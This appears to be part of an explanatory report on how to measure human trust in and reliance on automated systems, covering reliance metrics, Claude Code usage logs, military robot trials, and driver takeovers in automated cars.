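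The difference matters when a company wants to change something. Suppose the drone in the earlier example really is 90 per cent reliable, and the company shows both supervisors its record. The first already believed this, so she keeps relying on it 95 per cent of the time. The second raises her belief from 0.7 to 0.9, her score rises from 3 to 7, and she almost stops taking over. A model that had predicted both supervisors' actions perfectly until then could still have mispredicted which of them the record would affect.

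Writing belief as a probability lets the company compare the *b* inferred from each supervisor's actions with the number of failures she says she expects. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) similarly asks people what they believe about an AI system separately from recording what they delegate to it. If the inferred and stated beliefs agreed for most supervisors, and the inferred ones didn't change when the company changed the stakes, the company could reasonably treat *b* as a measure of the belief behind their trust. If the two disagreed, either could be wrong. The model might still forecast takeovers well, but the company shouldn't use it to decide which supervisors trust their drones too little.

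## Scoring operators against whether the system was right

Some researchers would rather score operators' decisions than infer trust from them. They check for appropriate reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis favour this approach because measurements of trust don't show whether people depend on an AI system appropriately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, people who reported relying more on an AI system also followed its recommendations more often, with a correlation of 0.425, but that correlation doesn't show whether the recommendations they followed were correct.

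Appropriate reliance is easy to confuse with calibrated trust, which concerns the operator's attitude. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi et al., 2024) describes a 1994 experiment in which Bauhs and Cooke defined trust calibration as the relation between people's use of a system and its reliability. Information about the system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Accurate beliefs may therefore not be enough to make people use a system well.

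### Equal agreement, different mistakes

Suppose an early version of the drone company's landing software labels 100 gardens as clear or not clear, and is right about 80 of them. Two supervisors each accept its label 80 times. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance:

- over-reliance rate = wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice
- under-reliance rate = right advice rejected / all right advice

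| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 75 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 5 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Agreement with the software | 80% | 80% |
| Over-reliance rate | 25% | 80% |
| Under-reliance rate | 6% | 20% |
| Right final decisions | 90 | 68 |

A company that recorded only agreement would rate the two equally, although A catches 15 of the software's 20 mistakes and B catches 4. B accepts 80 per cent of the right labels and 80 per cent of the wrong ones, so there is no sign that she can distinguish them. She would have made more right decisions, 80 in all, by accepting every label.

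Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, distinguish how often people accept advice from how well they choose which advice to accept. Write *p* for the share of advice that is right and *a* for the share a person accepts. If she can't tell good advice from bad, the share of her decisions that she should expect to be right is:

*ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)

For B this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If she started accepting 90 per cent of the labels, still without telling right ones from wrong ones, her expected score would rise to 0.74. A designer might then credit a new display with improving her judgement when it had only made her accept more labels.

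In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised people's overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people accepted advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. People overrode 40.0 per cent of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them.

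Accepting too little advice also limits the score. Schoeffer and colleagues' formulas imply that if the software is right 80 per cent of the time, a supervisor who accepts fewer than 60 per cent of its labels will do worse than the software alone, however well she chooses which ones to accept.

### What the operator thought first

A's good results could mean that she uses the software well or that she ignores it and is good at judging gardens. To tell these apart, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had people answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. They then calculated two ratios:

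- relative AI reliance = times a person switched to right advice / times her first answer was wrong and the advice was right
- relative self-reliance = times a person kept her right answer / times her first answer was right and the advice was wrong

Here are two ways in which A could have accepted 75 right labels and 5 wrong ones:

| | A ignores the software | A uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| Right first answers | 90 | 75 |
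| Right final answers | 90 | 90 |
| Switches to right advice | 0 of 5 | 15 of 20 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0 | 0.75 |
| Right answers kept despite wrong advice | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Relative self-reliance | 1 | 1 |

In both cases her over-reliance rate is 25 per cent, but only because she and the software made the same five mistakes; she never gives up a right answer. Schemmer and colleagues require the person and the system together to do better than either alone, so they would count her reliance as appropriate only if she uses the software.

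They tried the ratios on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was right about half. For one group, the screen highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. Relative AI reliance was 39 per cent in this group and 30 per cent in the other (p = .05), while relative self-reliance was about 70 per cent in both. Average trust was almost the same, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the difference in reliance.

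Schemmer and colleagues took the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the group without highlighting may simply have been reluctant to change their minds. They switched from a right answer to wrong advice 28 per cent of the time and from a wrong answer to right advice 30 per cent of the time. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the rate of switching to right advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice, so a result of 1 means that people switch equally often either way. The published averages give about 1.05 without highlighting and 1.27 with it, so highlighting may have helped people a little to tell right advice from wrong. The ratio can't score supervisor A because she never switches to wrong advice, which would mean dividing by zero.

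### Too much advice, or the wrong advice

An operator can perform worse by following a system's advice too often or by following it in the wrong cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure these two losses in performance separately. Their measure of how often a person follows the system is her switch rate, which counts only cases where she first disagreed with it.

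Suppose a supervisor and the landing software disagree about 100 gardens. In daylight the software is right about 45 of 50, and at dusk it is right about only 15 of 50. Each right decision earns one point. Guo and colleagues' method compares her expected score with three others:

| Decision-maker | Follows software in daylight | Follows software at dusk | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the software | 50 | 50 | 60 |
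| Ideal decision-maker | 50 | 0 | 80 |
| Ideal decision-maker who must follow the software 60 times | 50 | 10 | 76 |
| The supervisor | 40 | 20 | 64 |

The baseline is 60, because always following the software beats always following the supervisor, who would score 40. The most that choosing case by case can add is therefore 80 − 60 = 20 points. The method expresses both losses as shares of those 20 points:

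- reliance loss = (80 − 76) / 20 = 20 per cent
- discrimination loss = (76 − 64) / 20 = 60 per cent

The supervisor follows the software too often, 60 times instead of 50, but warning her to trust it less would address only the smaller loss. Telling her that the software does badly at dusk could help a lot more.

The points can also reflect how serious each error is, so that lowering a parcel onto a child counts for far more than a needless delay. If the supervisor and the software are equally likely to be right about a garden, the supervisor loses nothing by going with either judgment. A simple over-reliance rate makes neither distinction, because it counts every wrong acceptance equally.

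Guo and colleagues used the method to reanalyse an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the advice had not improved people's results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the advice too often, but found that this reduced their performance very little and that most of the loss came from following the advice on the wrong questions.

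That finding depends on how well the ideal decision-maker could have done, which is hard to estimate when every question is different. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treated each case as unique, so their ideal decision-maker in effect knew the answers. Some of what they count as poor discrimination may therefore be unavoidable mistakes. They also ran a version that grouped similar cases, and report that it supported their conclusions. Even so, we can't tell from this method whether somebody with a high discrimination loss misjudges the system or herself.

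It also needs a first answer from the operator, and asking for one may change what she does next. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may stick to their first guess, and another of Guo and colleagues' reanalyses supports the concern. When people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, those who answered before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it immediately, but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

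### Twenty-two experiments and no agreed score

In an April 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis selected 22 studies from 729 search results. The studies measured appropriate reliance from people's decisions and took three views of what it is. Ten took the traditional view, which compares the final decision with the advice and the right answer. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The other two examined "dominance", meaning whether advice changes people's decisions for better or worse. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) explains that the dominance view measures this with odds ratios instead of proportions.

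The three views use conflicting names. If a supervisor starts with a wrong answer and switches to right advice, the traditional view calls this appropriate reliance, while the dominance view calls it "beneficial over-reliance". Researchers also calculate over-reliance differently. Suppose a supervisor accepts 10 of the software's 20 wrong labels. In five of these cases she had made the same mistake herself, and in the other five she gave up a right answer. She also disagreed at first with 20 right labels. Her over-reliance is then:

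- 10 / 20 = 50 per cent, if we count all the wrong advice she accepted;
- 5 / 15 = 33 per cent, if we count only cases where her first answer was right and the advice was wrong;
- 5 / 35 = 14 per cent by the formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix, which divides by all her initial disagreements with the software.

Companies therefore can't compare over-reliance figures unless they know the formula behind each one. Researchers also measured over-reliance more often (13 studies) than under-reliance (8 studies), although a company that wants its supervisors to use a system may care at least as much about under-reliance.

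Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, mostly people recruited online, and seven used a simulated AI system. Most tasks were one-off decisions with two possible answers. Somebody judging 16 hotel reviews has no chance to learn a system's particular mistakes, whereas an experienced supervisor may know that the landing software mistakes washing lines for fences. Raees and Papangelis want researchers to agree on standard measures and test them on realistic tasks with people who know the work.

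### Right answers and hindsight

Scoring a supervisor requires knowing which labels were right. For gardens, the company could ask experienced staff to review the camera footage, although this takes time and the reviewers may disagree.

Scoring decisions with hindsight can also make a sensible decision look bad. Suppose a garden is empty when the supervisor accepts the label "clear", and a dog then runs out of a shed. If the company judges the label by what happened next, her decision counts as over-reliance, even though nobody could have seen the dog. In an extreme case, she has no way to detect any of the software's 20 mistakes and would be right about only 70 gardens on her own. Her best policy is then to accept every label, but her over-reliance rate would be 100 per cent.

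For this reason, *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes judging people by outcomes from judging whether their strategy was sensible, given how well they and the system could be expected to perform. Guo and colleagues' method calculates the best strategy. It can be fair to the supervisor in the dog example only if the company can estimate how often labels are right in gardens that look like that one.

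Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object more generally to testing whether trust is calibrated by measuring whether people accept recommendations. They describe a hiker who reaches a fork in fog with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. She takes it, finds no shelter, slips on wet ground and injures her head. A reliance score would count this as accepting correct advice, but she might have done better to wait, turn back or ask somebody with more experience.

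Benk and Sokol argue that this way of measuring calibration assumes that somebody knows the right answer, that the options are fixed, and that the standard of success stays the same, although advice can change what people want. They accept these assumptions for well-defined problems and think Guo and colleagues' method works only for those.

The critique is weak against scoring labels for gardens, since there are two options and somebody can check the footage. It is much stronger when a drone slows down in a gust over a street. The supervisor could wait, send the drone to another landing place or ask a colleague, and experts might still disagree afterwards about which was best. But Benk and Sokol don't offer a better score. They would judge decisions partly by how people made them, and they admit that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success.

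### Supervision without advice

Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 publications and found two main roles for automation. In cooperation, the system gives people information or a prompt, which they follow or reject. In delegation, it does most of the work by itself, as an automated vehicle does. Scoring appropriate reliance suits cooperation. A drone supervisor cooperates with the system when she checks labels, but most of the time she delegates the flying to the drones.

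While they fly, her score would depend on how the company divided up the time, as reliance rates do. She might also be right to take over but do it three seconds too late, and a score that only records "accept" or "override" would miss the delay.

Takeovers also make scoring harder, because the company can't observe what the drone would have done. If a supervisor takes over in eight gusts, the takeovers may all have been unnecessary or may all have prevented crashes. The company could replay the flights in a simulator to estimate which takeovers were needed, but the scores would then depend on the simulator's accuracy.

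Accurate systems also make few mistakes on which to score operators. If the finished landing software is right 95 per cent of the time and a supervisor handles 40 drops in a shift, she will see about two wrong labels, so her measured over-reliance rate can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Even supervisor A's 5 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 9 to 49 per cent. Testers can add mistakes in a simulator, as Schemmer and colleagues did by choosing reviews the AI got wrong, but supervisors may become more suspicious if they notice how often the software fails.

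### People who haven't used the system yet

Designers who want people to adopt a system need to know what those people think of it before they make any decisions with it. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, studied this stage with a questionnaire. They showed 938 people a short video about facial recognition, used either by the police or for payments. Participants then rated nine statements and chose one of seven phrases, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". Nobody had used the system in the video, so there were no decisions to score against whether the system was right.

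Beltrão and colleagues used the phrases to help interpret the questionnaire's numbers. They suggest that trust should generally be moderate to high, and that complete trust may be a warning sign. This is only a rough guide, because calibrated trust in a poor system would be low. Answers given at this stage can still serve as a baseline.

Trust ratings can also help after people start using a system. *Adjust for Trust* proposes giving people explanations only when their trust is low, in the hope of reducing under-reliance without an equal increase in over-reliance. A company couldn't time explanations this way using scores that it can calculate only once the right answers are known.

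A simulator would let the company score newcomers before they supervise real drones, which would be worthwhile. But it would leave out anyone who declined to try the software, and people designing for adoption most need to hear their reasons.

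## Observing operators of systems in service

Simulators can't easily reproduce long experience or real danger. The 17 army aviators described earlier spent about 20 minutes with the automation they rated, and no real aircraft was at risk. The AI company Anthropic reports that users of its programming tool Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week on it. Researchers who observe people at work or on the road can study habits that take months to form, in people who face real consequences when a system fails.

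Researchers who observe a system in service don't control who uses it, what for, or how it is set up. Suppose a drone company finds that supervisors with three years' experience take control from the drones half as often as new ones. They may have come to trust the drones more. The difference could also be a selection effect, if supervisors who hated leaving the drones alone resigned in their first year. The average would then fall even if no individual supervisor took over less often. The company may also give experienced staff the busiest shifts, when they have less time to take over. And if they learned the job on a console that started every flight in automatic mode, they may have kept that setting, which is a default effect.

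Length of experience is also a crude measure, since a supervisor with 500 hours in calm weather has learned little about how her drones handle gusts. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, point out that some earlier studies on real roads did not control how long people drove, how much time passed between drives or what happened on the way. In their simulator experiments, 45 people each made five drives in a car that steered and controlled its speed. Changes in their trust and in their glances away from the road depended partly on whether the car sometimes reached its limits and prompted them to take over. Walker and colleagues similarly recommend measuring experience by the range of situations a driver has met as well as by distance.

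### Coding agents: more delegation and more interruptions

Claude Code is an AI agent, a system that can take actions such as editing files and running programs. By default, it asks the user to approve each action. Users can delegate by turning on automatic approval, or intervene by stopping the agent while it is working. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses Claude Code's logs to compare users with different amounts of experience. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

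| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

An analyst with only the approval figures would probably conclude that trust rises with experience, while one with only the interruptions would conclude that it falls.

Anthropic attributes the two trends to a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

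Experienced users' greater use of automatic approval could plausibly account for the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose people interrupt 21 per cent of turns when automatic approval is on and 1 per cent when they approve each action themselves. If new users have it on for 20 per cent of their turns, they interrupt 0.2 × 21 + 0.8 × 1 = 5 per cent overall. If experienced users have it on for 40 per cent, they interrupt 0.4 × 21 + 0.6 × 1 = 9 per cent. The overall rate nearly doubles, although experienced users watch no more or less closely than new users in either mode. I have invented the rates of 21 and 1 per cent, and the published approval figures count sessions instead of turns. The company could check the explanation by reporting interruptions separately for each mode.

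Anthropic also writes that the gradual rise in automatic approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". But the average would also rise gradually if users each turned automatic approval on suddenly, at different times, and never turned it off. A user might do this after a good week with the system, or because approving each action had become tedious. The study has no trust ratings that could help show whether each user's trust grew gradually.

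Many interruptions also have little to do with distrust. Claude, the AI model behind the tool, sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. A correction might mean that the agent had made a mistake, or only that the user had forgotten to mention something. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. In 7 per cent, the user had enough help to carry on alone, and in another 7 per cent they wanted to take the next step themselves.

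### Other explanations for the same logs

Selection could produce both trends without anyone changing their behaviour. If 20 of 100 new users always use automatic approval and 80 never do, the group interrupts 5 per cent of turns at the invented interruption rates. If 50 of the 80 cautious users then give up on the product, the share of users on automatic approval rises from 20 to 40 per cent, and the group interrupts 9 per cent of turns.

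The most experienced users in the study were unusual. The study covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, and the company published it on 18 February 2026. To reach 750 sessions by then, a user had to average about five a day, including weekends. People who used the tool that much probably differed from the typical new user from the start.

A person's 750th session also comes later than their first, so they may be using a better model by then. Anthropic has some evidence that better models don't fully explain the difference. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, and it grew smoothly instead of jumping when a new model came out. But this evidence is about very long turns and may not apply to approvals or interruptions.

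Among the company's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This fall is compatible with the rise among customers, which was measured per turn rather than per session. If a typical session went from 60 turns with a 9 per cent intervention rate to 30 turns with an 11 per cent rate, interventions per session would fall from 5.4 to 3.3 even though the rate per turn rose.

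Harder tasks could also lead experienced users to interrupt more. In the logs, users interrupted more on complex tasks, and Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt more of them. The agent also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A well-timed question saves the user from having to interrupt, so a designer could lower the interruption rate by changing when the agent asks, without changing anyone's trust.

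Finally, approving every action is tiresome. Someone who has clicked "yes" 200 times without reading the requests may turn on automatic approval just to stop the clicking. The log would record a large increase in delegation, although this person had stopped checking long before. The company could look for such cases by recording how quickly people answered requests, and how often they refused one, in the weeks before they changed the setting.

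Different comparisons would help to separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Useful comparison |
|---|---|
| People move from approving actions to monitoring | The same person's interruptions with automatic approval on and off |
| Cautious people leave | Early and late sessions of people who stayed |
| Models improve | Equally experienced people before and after a new model |
| Experienced people attempt harder tasks | New and experienced people on equally difficult tasks |
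| Approving every action is tiresome | New users randomly given different default settings |

Several explanations are probably true at once. The company could also ask a random sample of people how much they trust the agent and why they changed the setting. Without those answers, even with good comparisons, the company would understand people's behaviour better than their trust in the agent.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how people interpret these figures, because it sells the agent. It argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI promote a similar view. Anthropic advises policymakers against requiring people to approve every action, a rule that would make its product slower to use. The advice may be sound, but the logs give it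 only limited support. They show that many experienced users stop approving each action, but not whether those users catch as many serious mistakes.

The company itself published the caveats about default settings, harder tasks and its changing user base. But privacy rules prevented its researchers from reading the sessions, so they relied on Claude to classify them. An independent group could learn much more if it had access to the same users' logs over time and permission to survey those users.

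### Soldiers with armed robots

People can abandon a coding tool they dislike, but soldiers usually have to use the equipment they are given. This makes it less likely that distrustful operators will disappear from the data, but it also makes use a poorer sign of trust. For the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, Mezzacappa and colleagues collected questionnaires, recordings and other data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events:

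| Event | Soldiers | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top war game | 13 | Imagined future forces with armed drones and four-legged robots |
| Demonstrations | 10 | Four types of drone equipment |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Simulated armed drone and four-legged robot |
| Mock battles | 18 | New systems, including an armed drone, with simulated munitions |
| Engineering exercise | 23 | Four-legged robot and AI mission-planning software |
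| Live-fire event | 24 | Armed drone (18 soldiers) or armed four-legged robot (6) |

Many of the soldiers worked with real machines in their normal units, but none of this was combat, so they had less to lose than in war. The researchers spent a month with soldiers at the mock battles, starting before the soldiers trained on the new equipment. They attached audio recorders to commanders and operators, clipped body cameras to operators, and filmed from tripods. Eleven members of one platoon completed trust questionnaires before training, which gave the researchers a baseline for each of them, and again after training and after each of two stages of the exercise.

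Mezzacappa and colleagues thought existing trust scales missed what matters to soldiers using weapons in battle, so they wrote new questions with advice from experienced soldiers at West Point, the US military academy. Many of the questions asked soldiers whether they would prefer AI or a "battle buddy" (a fellow soldier) for tasks such as staying concealed, providing covering fire and avoiding shooting their own side. These questions are much closer to the job than "The system is reliable", but the answers also depend on how good the soldier's partner is. Soldiers may always choose an excellent partner over an AI they trust a good deal, or choose an AI they don't trust much because their partner is careless.

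The new questionnaire did not work well. A factor analysis of answers from the virtual environment, the mock battles and the engineering exercise produced four factors. Three were fairly easy to interpret: whether the machine follows the plan and functions properly, whether it is negligent or dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth consisted of positive questions about trust that loaded negatively, the reverse of what the researchers expected. They concluded that this version may not measure trust clearly, partly because some questions were confusing or asked about two things at once.

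The sample may have contributed to the problem. Only 67 soldiers took part in those three events, a small number for this kind of analysis, and they did not all judge the same systems. If soldiers found the drone dangerous but capable and the planning software harmless but useless, differences between the systems could look like separate dimensions of trust.

Equipment failures limited the live-fire results. The researchers had planned for three groups to use drones with different levels of success, but the event ended when all three drones broke. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers using it could adjust the weapon's aim and complete a round of practice. A breakdown may be useful for studying how trust falls, but the soldiers stopped using the drones because none worked, so their stopping is not evidence of distrust.

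The researchers were still collecting and analysing data when they published the paper in 2025, and it does not report how much the soldiers trusted the machines or whether their trust was calibrated. Its most useful finding so far is that even questions written for soldiers with their help need testing before anyone relies on the scores.

*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* reports that soldiers in an earlier exercise were slow to adopt the new technology even after substantial training. They may have distrusted it, but immature equipment also gives soldiers good practical reasons to do things by hand.

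### What the Pentagon asks testers to measure

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises US military testers on such problems. It distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, and warns that questionnaires alone are not enough to test how people and autonomous systems work together. It lists poorly calibrated trust among the risks of inadequate testing.

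According to the guidebook, testers should adapt their methods to the operator's role. When a person is "in the loop", approving or rejecting actions the system recommends, testers should check whether the interface gives the person enough information to decide. When a person is "on the loop", monitoring the system and intervening only when necessary, testers should check whether the system detects problems and alerts the person, and whether the person responds effectively. A drone supervisor is mostly on the loop. A Claude Code user who turns on automatic approval moves from being in the loop to being on it, which is another reason to separate the two modes when comparing interruption rates.

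The Department of Defense also wants measures of whether people understand the situation, who is responsible for what, and how well people and machines communicate. Testers should allow for stress, workload and fatigue. These measures would help explain why people do or don't intervene. For example, if a supervisor doesn't take over because she thinks that is a colleague's job, a question about responsibilities would reveal more than a trust scale.

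The guidebook is advisory, and it says that validating measures of trust requires significant investment and specialist staff. For details, it refers testers to other work, including a 2022 toolkit for measuring trust in teams of people and machines. It also recommends continued testing after a system enters service, because autonomous systems may behave in new ways when conditions change.

In its discussion of policy, the guidebook cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The law also applies to operators' logs. If a drone company rewards supervisors for taking over less often, takeovers will probably fall, whether or not the supervisors trust the drones. A company that wants to learn about trust from takeovers should therefore not judge its staff by the same figures.

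### Automated parking

Researchers have studied interventions in cars for longer than in coding agents. In studies published in 2019 and 2020, Tenhundfeld and colleagues examined how often drivers took over from an automated parking system. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* reports that intervention was associated with distrust of the system.

In a follow-up study, *Trust in Automated Parking Systems*, Tenhundfeld, de Visser, Phillips and colleagues had people park a Tesla Model X both by hand and automatically. Participants trusted the automation more for parallel parking than for perpendicular parking, where it was less efficient than they were. The researchers then surveyed owners of cars with automated parking, who reported using it more for parallel parking, consistent with the experiment.

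de Visser and colleagues conclude that drivers had calibrated trust in a system that often made errors. The results are better evidence that drivers could distinguish a more useful function from a less useful one. Someone could trust both functions far too much and still put them in the right order. Owners may also use automatic parallel parking more because they find that manoeuvre harder to do themselves, which would be a difference in self-confidence. The parking software of that period is now old, but the combination of an experiment with a survey of real owners is still a good way to check whether laboratory behaviour carries over.

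Interpreting a lack of intervention is harder. *Do you trust me?*, a 2023 study, tested how drivers responded when a car that seemed to drive itself swerved to avoid a sudden hazard. An experimenter in the back seat was secretly controlling it. Most drivers did not intervene, and the researchers inferred without using a trust questionnaire that these drivers trusted the system. Some may have, but others may have been too surprised to act, or may have thought that grabbing the wheel mid-swerve would be more dangerous.

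Drivers may also hold back from intervening because they want to see what the system will do. *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience* analysed conversations among groups travelling in a Tesla. People in ten of the groups (56 per cent) talked about experimenting with the automation. One driver let the car steer through a sharp bend while another vehicle approached, but was ready to stop the wheel if it kept turning. In a log, this would look like reliance, although the driver was testing the car because its behaviour was uncertain.

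### Takeovers on real roads

Interpreting takeovers in ordinary traffic takes a lot of work, as Wang and Zhou (2026) show in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. They collected 16,446 clips from 364 drivers of cars that can steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. Each clip runs from ten seconds before the system disengaged to ten seconds after, and combines video of the road with records of the car's movement, the driver's actions and the state of the automation.

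The researchers kept only 6,206 of the 16,446 takeover clips, or 38 per cent, for their main analysis. They removed takeovers that drivers made to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light, along with events whose context was unclear. If they had treated every takeover as a sign of distrust, they would have included many planned manoeuvres, such as leaving the motorway at the right exit, which do not indicate distrust.

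Even the remaining takeovers had possible causes other than distrust. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems and found many other reasons for disengaging. Drivers can explain their reasons in an interview, although they may not remember them accurately. Wang and Zhou's data show what happened on the road but include no trust ratings or explanations from the drivers.

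Takeover timing can also mislead analysts. In 65.6 per cent of takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged. An analyst whose log recorded only the moment of disengagement would overestimate those drivers' response times, and response time is a common proxy for trust.

Taking over did not end the danger at once. The researchers measured time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of these, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. The takeovers weren't necessarily mistakes, because brakes take time to work and the automation might have done worse. But an intervention can come too late to restore a comfortable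 margin, which a simple count of interventions would not show.

Wang and Zhou also investigated what led to disengagement. They fitted a model of braking to 822 cases in which drivers kept following the same vehicle after taking over, then used it to simulate what a person would have done during one second of automated driving. If the car closed the gap more aggressively than the simulated driver, a takeover was more likely to follow. This suggests that drivers often respond to how the car approaches a particular vehicle, so someone who generally trusts the car may take over because of a brief loss of confidence. However, drivers who have just taken over may brake more cautiously than they normally would, which would bias the comparison.

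The sample has its own selection effects. The researchers combined their own recordings from around Tampa, Florida, with others that volunteers contributed. All the cars carried equipment based on openpilot, a driver-assistance system that can control a car or record what the car's factory-fitted system does. Volunteers who install such equipment are probably more interested in automation than most drivers, and may be more willing to test its limits.

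A drone company could avoid some of these problems because it knows who its supervisors are and which flights they handled. After each takeover, once the drone was safe, it could ask the supervisor to choose from a short list of reasons, such as a planned change of route, an instruction from air traffic control or doubt about what the drone would do. It could also ask about a random sample of gusts in which she left the drone alone. Her answers might show that she trusted the drone, that she was waiting to see what it would do, or that she hadn't noticed the gust.
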